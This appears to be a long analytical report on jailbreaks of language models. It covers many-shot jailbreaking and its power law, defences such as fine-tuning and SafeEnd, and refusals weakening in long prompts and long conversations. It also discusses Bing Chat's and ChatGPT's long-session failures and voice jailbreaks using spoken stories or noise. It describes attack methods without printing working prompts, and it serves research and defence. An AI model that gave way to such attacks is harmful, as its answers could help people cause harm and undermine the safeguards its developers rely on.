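The second limit is that the study has no results for Gemini 1.5, which had the longest context window of all. Anthropic compared models using log-probabilities, which Google DeepMind did not provide for its models. The longest prompts of malicious requests took up less than a tenth of a million-token window, so the study did not measure what an attacker could do with the rest.

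### The power law

Counting harmful answers gives little information when almost every attempt fails. If a model refuses all 256 requests with two examples and all 256 with four, the count cannot show whether the second prompt brought it closer to complying. Anthropic therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, which is available even if the model never gives that answer.

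The negative log-probability is 0 for an answer that is certain and rises as the answer becomes less likely. In all three settings, its average fell with the number of shots n according to a power law:

average negative log-probability = C × n^(−a) + K.

C sets the starting level, a sets how quickly the model learns from more examples, and K is the level that remains even with unlimited examples. When K is 0, plotting both quantities on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope −a.

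The following figures are invented. They start with C = 10, a = 0.5 and K = 0, and the last two columns change one value at a time. The percentages are typical probabilities, converted from the average negative log-probability.

| Shots | Average negative log-probability | Typical probability | With C = 5 | With K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 8% | 0.2% |
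| 16 | 2.5 | 8% | 29% | 3% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% | 54% | 11% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% | 73% | 20% |

In this example, every fourfold increase in the number of shots halves the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. At five shots the typical probability is about 1%, so someone who tried a few dozen requests would probably see no harmful answers and might conclude that the attack did not work. At 256 shots it would work more than half the time. An attack can therefore seem to start working suddenly at a certain length even though the probability of a harmful answer rises smoothly.

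Halving C lets the attacker reach the same probability with a quarter of the examples, which is roughly how adding a second jailbreak can shorten the prompt. Raising K instead lowers the maximum probability the attack can reach. With K = 1, the typical probability could never exceed 37%, however long the prompt.

The example fits yes-or-no questions best, because the undesirable answer is a single word. An answer to a malicious request can run to several paragraphs, which makes any particular wording extremely unlikely. Anthropic's measurements for such answers were in the hundreds, compared with 10 or less in the example. These measurements track how the attack strengthens, but they don't convert directly into a success rate, because a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways.

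The formula is also an approximation. The models followed the straight line only once the prompt contained enough examples. Anthropic found that a modified formula with an additional parameter fit small numbers of examples better, but acknowledged that the improvement might be due to the extra parameter alone. A developer can use the original formula for a rough forecast within the range Anthropic tested, but extrapolating from 256 examples to several thousand would be much less certain.

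### How far in-context learning explains the attack

Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning, in which the model learns to answer harmful requests from examples in the prompt. On this account, the model picks up the pattern of compliance just as it would pick up a format for translations or invoices.

The main evidence is that harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. Anthropic gave the base model for Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six ordinary question sets covering logic, trivia and common sense. On each set, the negative log-probability of the desired answers fell as a power law with the number of examples.

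In another experiment, the researchers replaced the labels for the user and the assistant with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal vectors for the new labels came to resemble those for the original ones. The model had learned from the prompt alone which speaker was the assistant, which helps explain why changing the labels did not stop the attack.

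The effect of model size also suggests a link between in-context learning and the jailbreak, since larger models are often better at in-context learning and tended to need fewer examples to be jailbroken. But the evidence on size is mixed. For the jailbreak, Anthropic found that larger models had a larger exponent a. For two harmless question sets, tested on an older family of models, the best fit used the same exponent for every size, and only the remaining level changed. If the two kinds of learning share a mechanism, model size does not affect them in the same way on every task.

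A similar curve is only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, because power laws are common in machine learning and different processes can produce them. A more direct test would be to identify the parts of the network responsible for ordinary in-context learning, disable them, and check whether the jailbreak still worked. Anthropic did not report such a test and claimed only "some evidence" of a connection.

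The researchers proposed a simplified mechanism that would produce a power law. In their model, one part of the network extracts a vector from each example and averages these vectors to represent the task. With n examples, the average differs from its long-run value by a random error whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n. If the network's output changes smoothly with this average, positive and negative errors cancel to a first approximation, leaving an expected effect proportional to 1/n.

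This calculation comes from the conference version. The version released in April 2024 instead gave a rate of 1/√n for varied examples and 1/n for exact repetition. Neither calculation explains why the measured exponents differed across model sizes, and the researchers left tests of the mechanism to future work.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem offers a related explanation, because a model that shifts weight between a good and a bad component as it reads a prompt is also learning from that prompt. In its simplest form, the theorem predicts the right direction for the effect but a much faster change than Anthropic found. Once the bad component dominates, each additional sentence should reduce the remaining gap to full misalignment by a constant factor, so the model should become almost fully misaligned within a few more sentences. In Anthropic's experiments, the attacker had to multiply the number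 of examples to get each further reduction.

In-context learning may not be the whole explanation. Unusual speaker labels seemed to make the attack stronger, and Anthropic suggested that this might be because prompts with such labels were unlike the dialogues used in safety training, which would be a form of mismatched generalisation. The simplest reading of the evidence is that in-context learning explains why the attack improves with more examples, while gaps in safety training may affect how many examples an attacker needs to begin with.

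If many-shot jailbreaking works through in-context learning, it is hard to prevent without damaging an ability people rely on whenever they show a model how they want a task done. Anthropic's attempts to train models to resist the attack raised the number of examples it needed, but longer prompts still made it more effective.

### Why the failure has no clear starting date

When many-shot jailbreaking became possible depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. Eight short exchanges were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult users more than half the time, and these would fit easily into the 4,000-token windows of early 2023. Anthropic tested a newer model, so the models of early 2023 might have responded differently, but their windows were large enough for this attack.

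The personality test worked on the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in June 2023. Anthropic also ran it on Llama 2, whose 4,096-token window limited the number of examples. Neither result depended on the very long windows that developers introduced later.

Malicious requests needed more room because each example contained a full answer. At about 340 tokens per example, 32 examples would take up about 11,000 tokens and 128 about 44,000. Claude 2.0 complied with 4% to 18% of requests after 32 examples and 29% to 64% after 128. Claude's old 9,000-token window would have held only about 26 examples, so this part of the attack did depend on the expansion of May 2023. It did not need the 200,000-token window of Claude 2.1 or the million tokens of Gemini 1.5.

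The number of examples a many-shot jailbreak needed to work differed for insults, personality questions and malicious requests, and it changed if the attacker added a second jailbreak.

### Disclosure and what developers had not explored

Before announcing many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024, Anthropic met with many providers of large language models to present the attack and its work on defences. It also shared details confidentially with academic researchers and added some protections to its own systems.

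The announcement gives no date for the discovery or for these briefings. However, the study includes tests of the GPT-4 Turbo preview, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and its reference list shows that the researchers consulted OpenAI's model documentation on 28 January 2024. They were therefore probably working on the study before Google announced Gemini 1.5 in mid-February.

Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing. It wanted more researchers to work on a fix, since its own attempts had shown that the problem was difficult, and it hoped to encourage developers to share such findings openly. It also thought someone else would probably discover the attack soon, because the method was simple and short versions were already public. Finally, it judged that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, and that it was better to deal with the weakness before more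 dangerous models arrived.

The third argument is strong, given the papers by Rao and colleagues and by Wei, Wang and Wang. Keeping the method secret would have delayed only people who had not thought of adding more examples. The argument that the danger was limited is easier to dispute, because it relies on Anthropic's assessment of its own and competitors' models. The researchers accepted that malicious users could easily adopt the attack, but concluded that the benefits of disclosure outweighed this risk.

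Anthropic's researchers also wrote that a seemingly innocuous update such as a longer context window "can open attack surfaces unanticipated/unexplored by developers prior to deployment". They recommended that companies have one team look for new attacks and another check the safety of even minor product changes.

"Unexplored" is probably the more accurate word. Wolf and colleagues had published their theorem before Claude's window reached 100,000 tokens, and the few-shot attack was public before Claude 2.1 doubled that window, so the general danger was foreseeable by late 2023. Anthropic could have measured it without new theory or special equipment from May 2023, when it had full access to a model with a 100,000-token window.

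## Attempts to repair many-shot jailbreaking, and other failures in long contexts

When Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024, it said the simplest way to stop the attack completely would be to shorten the context window. The company wanted users to keep long inputs, so it tried training its models to resist the attack and adding text to the prompt. Other groups have since reported stronger fixes on different models. In 2025, researchers found that long prompts could weaken refusals even without harmful examples, so training against such examples may not solve this problem.

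### Anthropic's training experiments

In the power law for many-shot jailbreaking, a repair that only raises the starting level, C, forces the attacker to write a longer prompt. A repair that brings the exponent, a, close to zero or raises the remaining level, K, would limit the attack at any prompt length.

Anthropic first measured the effect of ordinary training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning both raised C as training went on, but neither reduced a.

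The company then trained models on the attack. For supervised training, it paired many-shot prompts of up to ten examples with harmless replies, and tested the model with up to 30 examples. For reinforcement learning, it gave a small Claude model similar prompts, also with up to ten examples, and penalised harmful answers. Both methods raised C but changed a and K very little. After enough supervised training, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, but adding harmful examples still made a harmful answer more likely.

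If K is 0 and training raises C from C₁ to C₂ without changing a, the attacker needs

(C₂/C₁)^(1/a)

times as many shots to reach the same probability. Take the invented example with C = 10, a = 0.5 and K = 0 again. The table gives the typical probability of a harmful answer before any repair, after doubling C, and after halving a instead.

| Shots | No repair | C raised to 20 | a lowered to 0.25 |
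|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |
| 4,096 | 86% | 73% | 29% |

Doubling the power law's coefficient, C, only quadruples the number of shots needed, so the attack reaches 54% at 1,024 shots instead of 256. At about 340 tokens per example, that prompt takes up about 350,000 tokens of a million-token window. If the exponent, a, were halved instead, the attacker would need 65,536 shots, or about 22 million tokens. The two repairs give the same result at 16 shots, so a developer who tested only short prompts could not tell which one would still work on long prompts.

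Anthropic accepted that raising C, which lengthens the prompt an attack needs, might be enough for a product with a limited context window. But an attacker can lower C and shorten the prompt by adding a second jailbreak. The researchers did not rule out that a different kind of training would work. Their training prompts never had more than ten examples, so they did not test training on much longer attacks.

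### Adding text to the prompt

Anthropic had more success when it changed the prompt before the model received it. It tested two such methods on requests about deception, using attacks that contained 205 examples. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 73% in the main experiment for the same category and number of examples. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt only reduced the 61% rate to 54%. Placing a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

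Anthropic did not say how much the warning would reduce the model's usefulness. A model given the warning might treat a novelist's long manuscript or a moderator's collection of abusive messages as a possible jailbreak. Anthropic also did not say whether the warning was among the protections it had already added to its own systems.

### Training on longer attacks

A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) claimed that training could change the exponent after all. Its experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's study.

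One study combined two repairs. The first was to remove from user input the special markers that chat models use to separate the user's words from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can do this, and an attacker then has to imitate a conversation using labels in ordinary text. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer, ordinary conversations, and a few number puzzles to preserve in-context learning. Half of the attacks used these imitation labels.

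Two language models then judged the answers to 100 questions from each of four test sets. These are the shares they judged inappropriate, mostly with 48 examples in the prompt:

| Test set | No repair | Markers removed | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
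| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Removing the markers was enough to stop nearly all the harmful answers, but not the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspected that this was partly because the small model could not interpret the imitation labels. A larger model might be able to, and unusual labels seemed to make the attack stronger in Anthropic's tests.

Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, so that on three of the four sets, more examples no longer made the undesirable answer more likely. On the first set of harmful requests, adding examples still raised its likelihood, but more slowly than before. From this slope, the researchers estimated that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. The Llama 3.1 models accept 128,000 tokens, four times the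 estimated length of the attack.

Ackerman and Panickssery attributed the difference from Anthropic's result to the imitation labels in their training data, but the length of the training prompts could matter just as much. Anthropic trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and tested on no more than 48, so their model was never tested on a longer attack than it had been trained on. The study is good evidence that training can flatten the curve within the trained range, but the exponent beyond that range is still unknown.

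The side effects were mild. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned new tasks from examples equally well. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, against 7.85 before, a difference that could be due to chance. But in long, ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. They did not find the fine-tuned model's answers inappropriate, and the researchers thought the change was mostly stylistic.

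The researchers also tried a more aggressive version that trained the model on the harmful answers inside the attack, to teach it to tell a fake assistant from itself. This flattened the curve very effectively, but they abandoned it because the model might have learned the bad behaviour too.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

A defence called SafeEnd needs no training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's request. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested GPT-4V.) They compared it with the method that had done poorly in Anthropic's test, which gives the model several examples of refusals. These are the success rates of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench requests:

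| Model | No defence | Several refusals | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The table is labelled as using 32 examples per attack, but according to the accompanying text, Llama's rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen's rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as prompts grew from 32 to 256 examples. So the undefended figures for these two models are probably their worst results at any length, which makes the improvement at 32 examples look larger than it was.

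The refusal's position mattered a great deal. On Llama, the same example reduced the attack's success rate to 4.2% at the end of the prompt, but only to 42.5% in the middle and 58.0% at the start. This may explain Anthropic's 2024 results, in which the refusals that barely helped came before the attack, while the successful warning appeared both before and after it.

Chen and colleagues based the defence on a theory that harmful examples act like a brief round of harmful fine-tuning, which one strong example of refusal can counteract. As they increased the number of examples from one to 16, the model's internal vector for a fixed harmful request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. In their mathematical argument, they treat the examples as a small disturbance, which seems doubtful for a prompt with hundreds of them, though the defence may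 work well even if the theory is wrong.

SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. On Llama, the average score on seven general tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and wrongful refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. On Qwen, wrongful refusals on one of these tests rose from 1.6% to 3.2%, still a low rate. Adding the example took about 0.05 seconds per request.

With 32 to 256 examples, the success rate stayed at or below about 4% on the four models that Chen and colleagues tested at these lengths. The researchers did not fit a power law to these results, so the low rates could mean either a smaller exponent or a higher starting level that a longer attack would eventually overcome. All the attacks they used were also older than SafeEnd. An attacker who knew that every prompt would end with a refusal could write examples to prepare the model for that refusal.

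The newest model in either repair study is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so neither study covers the leading models of 2026. Even without SafeEnd, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o complied with only about a tenth of the requests, so large commercial models had probably become harder to attack this way since Claude 2.0.

### Long prompts without harmful examples

If in-context learning explains many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker should need harmful examples for the model to learn from. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, May 2025) tested this by varying the content of the prompt.

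The researchers filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a mixture of the two, ordinary prose, or meaningless dummy text. Each prompt ended with one of 50 clearly harmful requests. They had excluded any request that a model answered without the filler. They tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, running each test five times with the examples in a different order. GPT-4o judged the answers.

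Harmless examples weakened refusals about as much as harmful ones, and more on the Llama models. Dummy text was at least as effective as harmful examples on those models. When Kim and colleagues filled the context window with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, the results depended mainly on the total length. Attack success rose sharply near 128,000 tokens, whatever the number of examples.

Two details of the experiment weaken the conclusion that length alone is responsible. First, the prompts in the main tests included an adversarial instruction meant to weaken refusals. With a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, though they became more vulnerable near the maximum length. Second, vulnerability did not rise steadily with length. With the adversarial instruction, models were vulnerable at 512 to 1,024 tokens, more resistant at longer lengths, and vulnerable again near the limit.

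Kim and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after its instruction training. Before training, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as Anthropic's explanation predicts. Afterwards, the model was better at resisting harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking. That training may have taught the model to recognise the harmful examples without making it refuse more reliably in long prompts generally.

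In November 2025, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, reported a similar effect without an instruction of this kind. They combined 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with long, harmless text about related subjects. They measured both how often a model did not refuse and how often it actually gave a harmful answer, as judged by a trained classifier. The second measure gave these results:

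| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

The increase on Llama is far too large to be chance, but the increase on Gemini is about five requests out of 80, which could be. Many-shot jailbreaking worked much better than harmless text on Gemini, so the prompt's content clearly still mattered there.

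Shah and colleagues concluded that length itself is a main cause of the loss of refusals. In their own comparison, however, unrelated filler had much less effect on Llama than related text of the same length. Kim and colleagues found that meaningless text worked well on models from the same family, although their prompts also included the adversarial instruction. Together, the studies show that a long prompt can weaken refusals without harmful examples, but not that length is enough without either an instruction or text on the same subject.

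Models also refused more reliably when the request came last. Shah and colleagues therefore recommended that applications place the user's request after any long documents. This change would take developers almost no effort, and it fits the finding that a refusal at the end of a prompt has the most influence.

### Whether models simply get worse at long inputs

Models also tend to do worse on ordinary tasks as inputs grow longer, and they often miss information in the middle of a long text. This general decline may be why they refuse less often in long contexts. Kim and colleagues connected their findings to this decline.

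The two measures in Shah and colleagues' study help to test the idea. A model that had merely become less capable should refuse less often but also fail to carry out the harmful request. Mistral behaved this way, refusing less as the text grew longer while its share of harmful answers fell slightly. For Llama and Qwen, the share of harmful answers rose substantially, which a general loss of ability cannot explain, because these models could still do what the request asked.

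The decline could still affect some abilities sooner than others. To refuse a request, a model must first detect that it is harmful, and a long text may impair that ability before it impairs the ability to answer. When the request was in the middle of the text, Qwen refused least often but also gave the fewest harmful answers, which suggests that it often failed to detect the request at all.

Shah and colleagues suggested another cause, which is that safety training usually shows a model a request followed immediately by a refusal. A request surrounded by thousands of words of harmless text looks quite different. This would again be mismatched generalisation, caused by the length and arrangement of the text rather than by a new modality. If they are right, developers could reduce the problem by including long documents in safety training. A good test would put harmful requests and equally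 difficult harmless ones into the same long texts and compare how quickly refusals and correct answers became less frequent as the texts grew longer.

### How much of the window the tests cover

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a million-token window in February 2024, when that length was unusual. In April 2025, OpenAI offered the same length with GPT-4.1, and Meta advertised ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout. Anthropic offered a test version of a million-token window for Claude Sonnet 4 that August, and did the same when it introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

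Published safety tests have not kept up with these lengths. Anthropic's longest many-shot prompts had about 70,000 tokens, and those of Kim and colleagues had 128,000, about an eighth of a million-token window. The sharp rise that Kim and colleagues found came near the context limit of the models they tested, so it is unclear whether a model built for a million tokens would fail at 128,000, only near its own limit, or not at all.

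### Long conversations without an attacker

Long sessions caused problems in a released chatbot before any developer offered a 100,000-token context window. Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat on 7 February 2023. Within days, users and journalists published long conversations in which it insulted them, argued about facts or said it loved them.

On 15 February, eight days after the release, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke answers in a tone the company had not intended. It explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. This copying resembles in-context learning, although nobody had deliberately filled the prompt with examples.

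On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one answer. It began to relax the limit four days later. Like a shorter context window, the limit prevented the model from receiving the long input that caused the trouble. It also interrupted long conversations that were going well.

Attackers can exploit a conversation in which a model has already been jailbroken. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used known jailbreaks on 15 models, most of them older open ones, and then asked unrelated harmful questions in the same conversation. On average, the models answered some questions that had failed in the first round, and these made up 9% to 12% of the test's 320 questions. But each question got about ten additional tries, so some of these successes may have come from repetition. Most of the conversations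 had only two turns, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of conversation length.

Agents build up long histories as they work, even when the user types very little. In early experiments, Shah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model refused a harmful task when they asked for it directly but was more likely to comply when the same request came within a long series of steps. They did not report a success rate, so the size of this effect is unknown.

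On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress could become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training might weaken as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many messages. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company the same day.

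OpenAI's statement came 1,000 days after the release of ChatGPT and 470 days after the announcement of GPT-4o. OpenAI took at most that long to discover the problem, since it said it had learned of it over time but did not say when. Microsoft had publicly described a related failure two and a half years earlier, so OpenAI had reason to test long conversations well before August 2025.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest GPT-5 model behaved as intended in more than 95% of a set of difficult long conversations, which the company had built from realistic situations. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard for judging them, so outsiders cannot easily compare this figure with other results. Because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, even a small failure rate in such conversations could affect many people.

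## Voice attacks from GPT-4o to full-duplex models

Speech sent to a native audio model is not text, so a text filter cannot read it directly, as it can a very long prompt. OpenAI began offering such a model to ChatGPT subscribers in July 2024. Two months earlier, researchers had published the first systematic measurement of voice jailbreaks against GPT-4o, but they had probably tested the older pipeline, which transcribed speech into text. Later studies tested native audio models and found that jailbreaks written as text often still work when a synthetic voice reads them aloud.

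### Which attacks each voice system admits

In a transcription pipeline, the language model receives only words. An attacker can read a text jailbreak aloud or play a hidden command whose transcript differs from what people hear, like those that worked on phone assistants in 2016. Tone, accent and background noise matter only if they change the transcript. A text filter can check the same words the model receives.

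A native audio model is open to the same spoken jailbreaks and to others that a pipeline would stop. Anyone with its weights can compute small changes to a recording that alter the answer, as with pictures. Noise or an unusual tone of voice may weaken refusals even when the words stay the same. If the model generates sound, it can also produce the wrong voice. Developers can still filter a transcript, but they need a separate speech recogniser to produce it, and it may omit features of the sound that influenced the model.

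OpenAI's first native voice system, Advanced Voice Mode, took turns with the user. It treated silence as the end of a turn, so a short pause or background noise could make it answer too early, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). GPT-Live is full-duplex, so it listens while it speaks. It has no separate turn detector and decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, interrupt or use a tool. An attacker can therefore add words while the model is answering and use their timing as part of the attack.

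GPT-Live also passes difficult questions to a text model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, so a single spoken request may involve two models with different safety training.

### From the announcement to GPT-Live

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 but released only text and image input and text output that day. It planned to start testing the new voice mode with subscribers in late June. On 25 June it said it needed another month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. A few users received the new voice by accident around that time, as Willison noted in *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (2024), and OpenAI confirmed the mistake.

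The alpha test began on 30 July with "a small group of ChatGPT Plus users" (OpenAI, quoted in VentureBeat). In October, OpenAI let developers connect their own programs to the same version of GPT-4o (*Introducing the Realtime API*, 2024). The successor for developers, GPT-Realtime-2, followed in May 2026, according to the newsletter article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

| Date | Release |
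|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o announced, without its native voice |
| 30 July 2024 | Advanced Voice Mode for a small group of Plus subscribers |
| 24 September 2024 | Rollout to all Plus and Team subscribers begins, except in the EU, the UK and four other countries |
| 1 October 2024 | Realtime API in public beta for paying developers |
| 17 October 2024 | Audio input and output in OpenAI's ordinary chat API |
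| 28 August 2025 | Realtime API generally available |
| May 2026 | GPT-Realtime-2 in the Realtime API |
| 8 July 2026 | GPT-Live in ChatGPT |

The October 2024 releases let outside researchers use a program to send the model thousands of recordings. Before that, they had to play each one aloud to a phone.

Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing GPT-Live* that GPT-Live replaced a ChatGPT voice mode that still used a GPT-4o-era model with a 2024 knowledge cutoff. Attacks on GPT-4o's audio therefore probably remained relevant to ChatGPT voice users until mid-2026, long after OpenAI had moved its text users to newer models.

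### The CISPA study and the system it tested

Shen and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, published their study on 29 May 2024. They chose five forbidden questions in each of six areas, turned them into synthetic speech, and played them from a laptop to a phone about ten centimetres away. The phone ran the ChatGPT app with GPT-4o selected. They labelled the answers by hand.

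They asked the questions in three ways. The first was to ask them plainly. The second was to add one of five jailbreaks that had worked well in text. The third was to build the question into a short story with a fictional setting, a character for the model to play and a plot that required the information. These are the success rates:

| Area | Plain question | Text jailbreak read aloud | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
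| Illegal activity | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.800 |
| Hate speech | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.800 |
| Physical harm | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.800 |
| Fraud | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.933 |
| Pornography | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.467 |
| Privacy violation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.867 |
| Average | 0.233 | 0.033 | 0.778 |

The stories raised the success rate from 0.233 for plain questions to 0.778, a little more than threefold. The study's abstract describes a rise from 0.033, which is more than twentyfold, but that is the rate for text jailbreaks, which did worse than plain questions. In the pornography category, the stories made hardly any difference.

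The text jailbreaks failed largely because of how the app handled them, rather than because the model resisted persuasion. They took an average of 171 seconds to read aloud, and a natural pause between sentences could make the app answer before it had received the question. The app also refused most of them even when the question was a simple sum, so Shen and colleagues suspected a safeguard that recognised well-known jailbreaks.

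The researchers described their target as a model that processes speech directly, but OpenAI had not yet released that part of GPT-4o. On 15 May, two weeks before the study appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT still used the old voice mode. The same day, Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that the app still used a speech recogniser called Whisper to transcribe speech and pass the text to GPT-4o. The next day, OpenAI added a notice to the iPhone app that the new voice mode was still to come.

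Shen and colleagues therefore almost certainly tested GPT-4o's text model behind a speech recogniser. Neutral, female and male voices produced identical success rates in all six areas, as one would expect from such a pipeline. With only five questions per area, though, a native audio model could have produced the same results.

The study showed that short stories, spoken in two steps, could get past the refusals of the ChatGPT app in May 2024. This is still evidence about a product that many people used, but it is little evidence of what happens when a model processes sound. In a later test on a native audio version of GPT-4o from June 2025, the same stories produced an average harmfulness score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for plain spoken requests. The change in architecture may not be the reason for the low score, because OpenAI had had a year to improve the model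 and the later test used different requests and a different measure.

### What OpenAI found before the release

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, nine days after the alpha test began. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked with the model from early March to late June. Ten started with unfinished versions, and 65 took part in the last phase, which used the voice mode in the iPhone app.

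In rare cases, GPT-4o began to speak in a voice like the user's without being asked. A pipeline that reads every answer in one fixed voice cannot fail this way. OpenAI trained the model to use only voices recorded by actors. It also added a classifier that checks the voice while the model speaks and stops the conversation if the voice does not match.

In OpenAI's tests, this classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages. Precision could be much lower in real use, where imitations are so rare that false alarms could outnumber correct ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnected some non-English conversations unnecessarily.

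OpenAI tested the model's refusals by converting existing text tests to speech with Voice Engine, its speech generator, and scoring transcripts of the spoken answers. The synthetic speech did not reproduce a real user's intonation or surroundings. Voice Engine could also misread a request, especially one with code or equations, and the transcripts omitted any sound effects or changes of voice in the answers.

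In one comparison made this way, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, below the near-perfect refusal figures elsewhere in the report. It wrongly refused 19% of harmless requests in text and 18% in audio. These small differences support OpenAI's conclusion that refusals taught in text carried over to speech. The company also tested 27 English-speaking voices from many countries and found no difference in how safely the model behaved.

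In the report's list of remaining problems, OpenAI said it had "anecdotal evidence" that poor recordings, background noise and echoes made the model's safeguards less reliable. Interruptions while the model was speaking had a similar effect, whether or not the user intended them. OpenAI gave no rates for these failures. These tests could not have revealed them or measured how often they occur, because they used clean recordings of single requests.

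### The first tests of native audio models

*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, October 2024) tested five models that process sound directly, namely Gemini 1.5 Pro and four open models that combine an audio encoder with an existing language model. (A different Yang and colleagues studied many-turn jailbreaking.) The researchers converted 350 of FigStep's forbidden questions to speech and asked each one five times. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. As in the FigStep study, an attack on a question counted as a success if at least one of its five answers was harmful.

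| Model | Typed question | Typed, with a request for detailed steps | Spoken, with the same typed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure is an average attack success rate of 69.14% for spoken questions across the four open models. Part of that rate is unrelated to speech, because the two SALMONN models use Vicuna, a language model without safety training. Speaking the questions instead of typing them raised their rates by only three to five percentage points. The evidence that speech got past safety training comes from the two Qwen models, whose language model had learned to refuse. Speech raised their rates by 33 and 28 points.

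Training a model to process sound can also make it less likely to refuse typed requests. The language model Qwen-7B-Chat answered 8% of the typed questions, while the two Qwen audio models compared with it answered about 20%. A developer who adds speech to a finished chatbot may therefore need to repeat some of its safety training in text as well.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal vectors. In Qwen-Audio, the vectors for typed harmful questions formed a separate group from those for typed harmless ones, but the vectors for the spoken versions were mixed together. Apparently, the language model could understand spoken questions but distinguished harmful from harmless ones less clearly than it did in text, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

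Meaningless sound could also change a model's answers. Adding a few seconds of silence or random noise to a typed harmful question changed the attack success rate on Qwen-Audio by up to 33 percentage points. Random noise also affected the SALMONN models, but silence had little effect on them. OpenAI's testers had noticed that noise could weaken GPT-4o's safeguards, and these tests measured an example of this in a much weaker model.

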